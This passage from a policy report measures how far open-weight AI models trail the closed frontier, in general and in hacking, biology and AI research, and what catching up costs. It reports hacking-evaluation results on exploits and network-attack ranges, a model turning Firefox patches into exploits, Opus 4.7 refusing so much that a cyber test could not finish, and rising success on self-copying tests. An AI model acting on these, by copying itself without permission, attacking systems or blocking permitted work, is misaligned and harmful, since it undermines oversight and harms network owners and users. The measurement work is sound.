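|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' votes | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest when measured by users' votes, the only measure here without a fixed set of answers to train for. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. It also assumed short texts of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can produce 20,000 tokens in a single answer, which leaves less of the card's memory for the model.

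The estimate is more than a year old, and the best open-weight models have grown in size much faster than the memory of gaming cards. But models small enough to fit on one card were also improving quickly, gaining 125 points a year in ratings based on users' votes, compared with 80 for the best models overall.

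## Is the lag the same for dangerous capabilities?

There is enough evidence to answer this only for cyberattacks. In 2026, most estimates put open-weight models about four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, which is longer than the general lag for some models and shorter for others. No one appears to have published an estimate in months for biological and chemical weapons, or for AI that speeds up AI research.

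A general index averages many skills, most of them harmless, so it can misstate the lag in dangerous ones. Lawmakers justify the extra duties on frontier developers by particular dangers, and a follower could be close behind on average but far behind in a skill that worries lawmakers, or the reverse.

### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023. Its first public analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), used two kinds of test.

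The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually need ten years of security experience. Every model got five attempts at each task.

The second was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack without help. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI averaged each model's progress over ten attempts.

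It tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had done about as well:

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on narrow tasks | 4 months (level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) | 5 months (level with Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Lag on the 32-step attack | Just under 7 months (level with Claude Opus 4.5) | Over 7 months (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
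| Cost of a full-length attempt at the attack | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 |
| Cost per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

The costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At those advertised prices, someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it can't do one of the steps at all.

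In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag has since shrunk most clearly on the narrow tasks, where it is now 4 or 5 months. On the long attack, GLM-5.2's lag is still within the earlier range.

Although the lag has shortened, the gap in capability may not have shrunk, because the leaders have been improving faster. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling about every eight months, and later put the doubling time at about 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a follower eight months behind can complete tasks about half as long as the leader's, which is also true of a follower five months behind at the faster rate.

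AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. But the ranges overstate every model's abilities, because they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results.

### Why the lag is longer on long tasks

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%. If the steps are independent, the first model completes the attack in 52% of attempts and the second in 19%. On short tasks the two would look nearly the same, so a tester could easily match the weaker one with a closed model that is slightly better and more recent.

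But this effect only makes differences easier to see. A follower exactly as reliable in every skill as a model from February would complete the long attack just as often, so its lag would be four months on both tests. If the lag really is longer on long tasks, the follower must lack something that short tasks barely measure.

A single missing skill could explain GLM-5.2's result on "The Last Ones". A model that lacks a skill needed for only one of 70 separate tasks can lose at most a seventieth of the total score. In a chain of steps, the same weakness can end the attempt. The trade site TechInformed describes the steps of "The Last Ones" as largely sequential, with the later ones requiring longer work and more specialist knowledge. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like a specific obstacle than general weakness.

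The model may also have trouble with planning and keeping track of its work over a very long attempt. AISI couldn't tell from the results which explanation was right. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model did best on short, bounded tasks and less well on multi-stage scenarios and open-ended research, which fits either explanation.

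The evidence for the longer lag is still limited. AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treats the ranges as weaker evidence. GLM-5.2's two lags also differ by only one model generation, the step between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about three months apart.

### Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than in general

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was one to six months behind the leaders on general indexes. A week after Moonshot announced the model, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation of the model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

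They used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. A model scores higher the closer it gets to a working exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model reached the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
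| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The institutes could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not estimate the lag in months. They turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what those models could do, so ordinary users would have found them less helpful for an attack than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

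The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the weak cyber results come from the model's training data. American officials accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would include few good examples of hacking but plenty of ordinary programming.

The explanation is plausible for Kimi K3, but it doesn't seem to hold for Chinese models in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall but only four in hacking.

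### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI has a version of its capabilities index that uses only cybersecurity tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Lee and Barry estimated the lag from Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on that index.

Mantell and Stewart report in Epoch AI's newsletter that GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leaders in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

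Epoch AI's six to seven months is longer than AISI's result for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks, mostly because the end dates differ. AISI counts from one release to the next, while Epoch AI counted to mid-October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Counted to the announcement, the lag is about four or five months. The October figure is more useful for knowing what anyone could download that day, while AISI's is better for comparing developers.

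### A past lag doesn't predict how soon others match a jump

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. The open-weight models in its July study matched closed models from before those jumps. AISI therefore cautioned that the four-to-seven-month lag it found did not show when open-weight models would make similar jumps.

For example, suppose the leader and the follower both gain one point a month, and the follower is five months behind. The leader then finds a better training method and gains ten points at once. At its old pace, the follower needs 15 months to reach the leader's new level. If it learns the same method, it might need only a few.

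The measured lag can't be used to predict which will happen. For five months after the jump, the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before the jump, so the measured lag stays at five months and starts to grow only after that.

Followers can also improve suddenly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after GLM-5.2. The company, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributed every gain to post-training on the same base model, so it did not have to repeat the large initial training run. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while the company tested and strengthened its safety controls.

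People disagree about whether GLM-5.3 matched the April jump. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that it reached the level of Mythos Preview "by all measures". On Epoch AI's index, it scores five points lower. If Lambert is right, capabilities that Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations in April were available for anyone to download within about five months.

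The next open-weight model gives firmer evidence. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's October model with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports the detailed results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
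| Small company network with standard protections, starting inside it | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Similar network with stronger protections, starting outside it | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; similar average progress |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so open-weight models had probably matched the April jump in hacking ability within seven months. They seem to have taken about as long on general indexes, so the jump did not delay followers by much.

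With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and AISI says it can't rule out modest differences between the two models. Both scored zero on the hardest range, which shows that both are below the level it requires, but one could still be better than the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had reached that level, completing the range every time they finished a run. AISI expects open-weight models to catch up with today's closed frontier during 2027.

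AISI did not test exploit development this time. Kimi K3 was furthest behind in that skill in July, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be well behind in it.

At its October release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on a general index but up to four and a half months behind in hacking. The hacking lag could be shorter, because AISI compared the model with Mythos 5 and not with closed models from later in the summer. Part of the lag may also be deliberate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the amount of hacking data before releasing the weights.

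If that lowered the model's scores, the measured lag partly reflects what Moonshot wanted its model to do. Someone who downloads the weights could try to train the missing skills back in, and another developer could choose not to limit them. This part of the lag could therefore shrink much faster than a part caused by a shortage of chips or researchers.

A follower can also be dangerous before it catches up. In another study, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, without matching the October leaders, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

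### Biology and chemistry

Most public results on biology and chemistry show what the best models can do, without separate figures for open-weight models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares models with scientists who have PhDs or similar experience. The scientists scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. The best models passed the scientists' biology score in early 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%.

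AISI also found that non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The report puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones, but that estimate comes from outside data on general capability.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, comes closest to measuring the lag in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but it gives no number for biology alone. The comparison is also incomplete because Opus 4.7's safeguards made it refuse so many requests that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

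CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, using a set of sensitive biology questions. It measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, but this is weak evidence of its biology knowledge.

General science tests can't substitute for tests of dangerous capabilities. On GPQA Diamond, which includes biology and chemistry questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. The test is nearly saturated, and it doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

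Governments may know more than they publish. AISI tests some open models and keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret to prevent misuse. But no public figure supports the premise that followers are far behind in capabilities related to biological or chemical weapons. Using the cyber lag instead would be a guess, because a single model's lag in hacking can differ from its general lag by months in either direction.

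For these weapons, the danger may begin once a model can guide a non-expert through a particular procedure. If so, whether any open-weight model has reached that level matters more than how far open-weight models trail the leaders. The leaders passed AISI's expert baseline for biology questions in early 2024. If the general lag of four to eight months also held for biology, open-weight models passed it by about the end of that year. But answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, and the level at which a model becomes dangerous is uncertain.

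### AI research

Regulators worry about AI that does AI research because it could make AI advance faster than anyone can oversee. Here, too, the available tests show a gap between leaders and followers but don't measure it in months.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analyzing data, building interactive tools and designing research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best, at roughly the same level, though neither reliably met Epoch AI's standards. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. The tasks are more like an analyst's job than like training a better model.

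CAISI has an unpublished software test in which models rewrite existing programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was four months older, so its lag on this test was more than four months. Its developer had described its coding as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The test covers only the programming part of AI research, not choosing experiments or interpreting results.

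AISI's own tests measure dangerous capabilities more directly. They include simplified AI research tasks and tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers. Success on the self-copying tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but AISI reports this only for the best models overall.

Unreleased models matter even more for the lag in dangerous capabilities than for the general lag, because a developer can use them to build its next models. A regulator could only find out how far ahead the leaders are by testing the models they use internally.

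## What does it cost to catch up, and how do followers do it?

Matching an existing level of AI capability gets cheaper every year, even though setting a new record gets more expensive. On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though this rate is very uncertain, and the cost of the largest training run grows three- to fourfold. Both figures cover only the final training run. A follower also has to pay for experiments, staff and data, but it can save on these by copying the leaders.

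### Two costs that move in opposite directions

Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a developer keeping up with that trend has to spend 3.1 to 3.8 times as much on its largest training run as it did the year before. The few public cost figures roughly fit this, with growth of about threefold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more in 2020 and cites a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

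Outsiders can't tell whether the largest run has kept growing this fast, because no public estimate since 2025 exceeds the one for Grok 4. Total spending on compute has certainly kept growing this fast. Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year in 2026, based on its third-quarter pace. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That money also pays for experiments and serving customers, so these totals show only what the leaders could afford to spend on one run.

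The cost of reaching an existing level falls because developers find better training methods, known as algorithmic progress. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a level that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later. The table extends both trends for three years. It assumes that the first run costs $30 million, that the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, and that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year.

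| | Largest run | Its cost | Compute to match the first run | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 FLOP | $30 million | 10^25 FLOP | $30 million |
| After 1 year | 4.5 × 10^25 | $104 million | 1.7 × 10^24 | $3.8 million |
| After 2 years | 2.0 × 10^26 | $360 million | 2.8 × 10^23 | $490,000 |
| After 3 years | 9.1 × 10^26 | $1.2 billion | 4.6 × 10^22 | $63,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and a real follower could not build a competitive model for $63,000. But the two costs diverge so fast that an estimate of what a frontier model costs is useful only with a date and a level of capability attached.

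### How uncertain is the sixfold rate?

The estimate comes from a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from using more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the study compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

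The weak point is k, which is estimated from just 12 models from one company. Compute requirements fall fourfold a year with the value from Llama 2 alone, and twentyfold with the value from Llama 3.1. Across the full range, they fall by a factor of 1 (no change) to 50, so a level that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach now would take between 2 × 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP a year later. The equation also uses the same rate of progress at every scale, which may be wrong.

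The true rate for followers may well be higher than sixfold. The study leaves out distilled models, although distillation is one way followers save compute. It also tracks the most capable models of each period, whose developers have enough compute to waste some. When it instead tracks the models with the most efficient methods, the central estimate rises to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

A post on the LessWrong forum, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a much higher rate. For some capability levels, its data show a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall. One commenter thought these figures were reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score but too high for real algorithmic progress. A developer can raise its score on a particular test more cheaply than it can raise general ability.

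DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index eight and a half months later, with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. This recent comparison implies that the compute needed falls roughly fifteenfold a year, a rate between these estimates. But GPT-5's compute estimate is speculative and could be wrong by far more than a factor of seven.

Costs fell more slowly in older examples. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a decline of a little under fourfold a year, even including the effect of cheaper chips. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 cost two years earlier, a decline of about threefold a year.

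### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known figure for the cost of catching up is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Many readers mistook this for the whole cost of building the model. Cloutier and colleagues found that V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, on benchmarks of the time.

DeepSeek's technical report puts training at 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. At the $2 hourly rental price DeepSeek assumed, that comes to about $5.6 million. According to the report, this total excludes earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $74 million at Epoch AI's figure of $36,000 per H100. A buyer can reuse the chips for the next model but needs the money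 to buy them upfront.

The $5.6 million is still a reasonable figure for the cost of the final run. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same price per operation, a run at the EU's threshold would cost about $17 million. People often compare the $5.6 million with the $100 million reported for GPT-4, but the two figures may not cover the same things.

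Anthropic's spending gives a better idea of the full cost. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rates Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, slightly above the original GPT-4. In 2023, the year before it caught up, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure. This covered training, experiments and serving customers, but not salaries. It was many times what a single training run the size of Claude 3 Opus's would have cost.

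A follower with the same ambition would need less today because it could learn from what others have tried. But experiments and staff don't become six times cheaper each year, so they make up more of the cost of catching up as the final training run gets cheaper.

### The price of using a model

The price users pay for answers from a finished model has fallen much faster than the cost of training. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. People often quote this figure as if it applied to training.

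In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. The price of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive.

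If so, part of the decline comes from shrinking profit margins, which don't make training cheaper. Developers may also sell answers at a loss to win customers. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study of prices, found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year and estimated that better algorithms contributed about threefold.

Followers benefit indirectly when models become cheaper to run. This lowers the cost of buying or generating another model's outputs to train on, and of reinforcement learning, which requires a model to make huge numbers of attempts at problems.

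### Copying methods and hiring people

A developer with less compute than the leaders can try to find better methods or copy theirs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers the first approach unpromising. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models. Testing ideas takes compute, so the companies with the most compute can test the most ideas.

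Copying avoids most of that expense. If a leader tries twenty ideas and one works, a follower that learns which one can skip the other nineteen. Even just knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to look. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leader makes an advance, and the others then work out how the leader did it and catch up. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months later.

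Leaders have responded by publishing less. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 four years later. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies.

This channel works best for followers with money. Meta offered top researchers very high pay in 2025, when it was trying to catch up. The channel works less well for Chinese companies. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, adjusted for purchasing power, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Chinese developers have kept up anyway, so they must get much of what they need from published work, their own research and the models themselves.

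### Building on open weights and better chips

Followers can skip the most expensive step, the original training run, by starting with an open-weight model's parameters and training them further at a fraction of the cost. The result depends heavily on the quality of the original model, so followers can quickly get near the best open-weight model this way but are unlikely to pass the leaders.

Companies that train their own models from scratch also learn from open-weight models. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investor Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines did its own initial training for Inkling but began the next stage with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The essay says Western developers may legally learn from a Chinese open-weight model, while the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way. Each strong open-weight release therefore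 helps other followers, including American ones.

Better chips lower the cost for everyone, but by far less than algorithmic progress does. A 30% yearly improvement cuts the hardware cost of a given run by about 40% over two years. Followers that rent AI chips may not have benefited in 2026, because demand had raised the hourly rental price by about 30% by May.

### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small model to reproduce a larger model's full set of probabilities for each next word. Followers usually can't get those probabilities from a closed model. The word now mostly refers to training on a stronger model's written answers, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

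Leading developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it without permission. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

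The US government took up the complaint in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

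Several AI experts also objected that the officials had not justified the claim and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In their view, breaking a company's terms of service is different from stealing its technology.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, more than five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. That is still too little time to train a model of that size from scratch, but it could be enough to train on Fable's answers at a late stage, since Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 within two months through post-training alone. Xian's argument also doesn't apply to Anthropic's February accusation, which was about earlier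 Claude models.

The 16 million exchanges are a small amount of text by the standards of AI training. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the answers would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the training data DeepSeek used for V3. They would cost about $480,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. Long sessions with coding agents could contain ten times as many tokens, but the total would still be about 2% of V3's training data, divided among three companies.

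A small amount of distilled data can matter if it comes at the right stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, explains that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. There, the model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training reinforces whatever worked. This is slow if the model almost never succeeds. A model that solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts might solve it once in ten after imitating a stronger model's solutions, and it can then learn quickly from its own attempts.

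The same post argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning itself, which requires a follower to have its own compute, training problems and skill. It describes distillation, which Zyphra also uses, as a cheap substitute for human experts, and suggests that Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write similar data if they had to. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies with their own data.

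Moonshot's progress in hacking supports the view that distillation isn't essential. Anthropic's filters make hacking skill hard to copy from Claude, and The Decoder linked them to Kimi K3's weak cyber scores. But by autumn Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on the UK institute's simulated networks, so Moonshot probably developed much of the skill in other ways.

Blocking distillation is also getting harder. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes the best open-weight models as strong enough to serve as teachers, so followers no longer need access to Claude or GPT. A leader that closes every suspicious account can slow down the first follower, but later followers can learn from the first one's published weights.

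### What could lengthen the lag

The most direct threat to followers is a shortage of compute. The leaders' share of the world's AI chips is growing, and they can pay for more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Copying a method may take little compute, but long reinforcement learning runs and serving millions of customers take a lot.

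American export controls make the shortage worse for Chinese developers. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, has a large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030, but says the controls limit the company's most important ways of scaling up.

However, smugglers get around the controls. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $36,000 each, that sum would buy about 83,000 H100s, enough for 40 clusters like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 but only about 5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. Smuggling on this scale can therefore sustain a follower, but still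 leaves it with far fewer resources than a leader.

A leader can also keep its best model to itself. Followers then have no outputs to distill and can't study the model for clues about how it works. Claude Mythos Preview doesn't show how much this would delay them, because Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, two months later. By the time Moonshot matched that level, followers had been able to use Fable 5 for almost five months.

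The largest change could come from AI that speeds up its owner's research. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader and both gain 14 points a year on the ECI, the recent trend that Epoch AI measured. If AI then doubles the leader's pace while the follower's stays the same, within a year the lag grows to eight months and the score gap grows from about 5 points to 19.

This hadn't clearly happened by late 2026. In October, Epoch AI answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research. Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November was above the earlier trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point. Followers can also use AI, including the leaders' public models, in their own research, so a leader gains a lasting advantage only to the extent that its internal models are better than anything its competitors can use.

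### Does cheaper training help followers or leaders?

Pilz and colleagues argued in 2023 that more efficient training helps both small and large companies. Better chips and algorithms have an "access effect", because a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", because a developer with the same money can reach a higher level. A small company can then build last year's best model, and a large company can use the same improvement to build something better.

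In their illustration, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual all start out unable to build a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to build one first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can reach. Dangerous capabilities would also appear first at a few rich developers and spread later.

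The argument can be made quantitative by treating capability as a function of effective compute, meaning money multiplied by operations per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency. If both developers' effective compute grows at the same rate, then:

lag in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, chips improve by 30% a year and budgets stay fixed, effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is then about 13 months behind. If both developers also triple their spending every year, the lag falls to about nine months. The follower never catches up in either case, because the leader's effective compute grows just as fast.

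In 2026 the best open-weight models were only about three to six months behind. In this formula, with spending tripling, a lag that short means the follower has between a fifth and a half of the leader's effective compute. Moonshot almost certainly has much less than that, since all the AI chips in China together roughly equaled OpenAI's. Copying and distillation probably explain part of the difference. The leaders also seem to have spread their compute over many projects instead of putting it into the largest possible model, and algorithmic progress may be faster than sixfold. The available data can't separate these explanations.

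The main prediction has held up so far. Access has widened, with several new companies near the frontier, but only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set records on the main indexes over the past year. The top score has also risen faster than before, as expected if efficiency gains help the leaders too.

Compute is a poor guide to the order within the leading group, though, as Google's and xAI's falls in the rankings showed. OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI, but Anthropic held the highest ECI score by November 2026. A company seems to need a very large budget to reach new capabilities first, but among companies with such budgets, research and priorities decide which one gets there first.

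Pilz and colleagues also noted that followers do catch up completely on tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model makes little practical difference. For example, software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements mattered little. Once a leader reaches the ceiling, efficiency gains help only the developers still below it.

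Similarly, open-weight and closed models now get almost the same scores on saturated benchmarks. The top ECI score is still rising, so there is no sign of a general ceiling. But a particular dangerous task may require only a fixed level of skill. Someone who wants to break into a poorly defended network needs only a model that can do it reliably, even if the leaders have a much better one.

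## Do counts based on training compute miss developers who have caught up?

Counts based on training compute do miss developers who have caught up. In early 2026, neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had a model with a training compute estimate above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. GPT-4 is above that threshold, but both developers' best models scored at least 20 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The largest followers have probably crossed the EU's threshold since then, but they are probably still far below the American one.

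### Similar scores from very different amounts of compute

Epoch AI's mid-2026 table gives both a training compute estimate and an ECI score for some models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 122 to 134 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 | 144 to 154 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 | 146 to 158 |
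| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | 143 to 152 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 145 to 155 |

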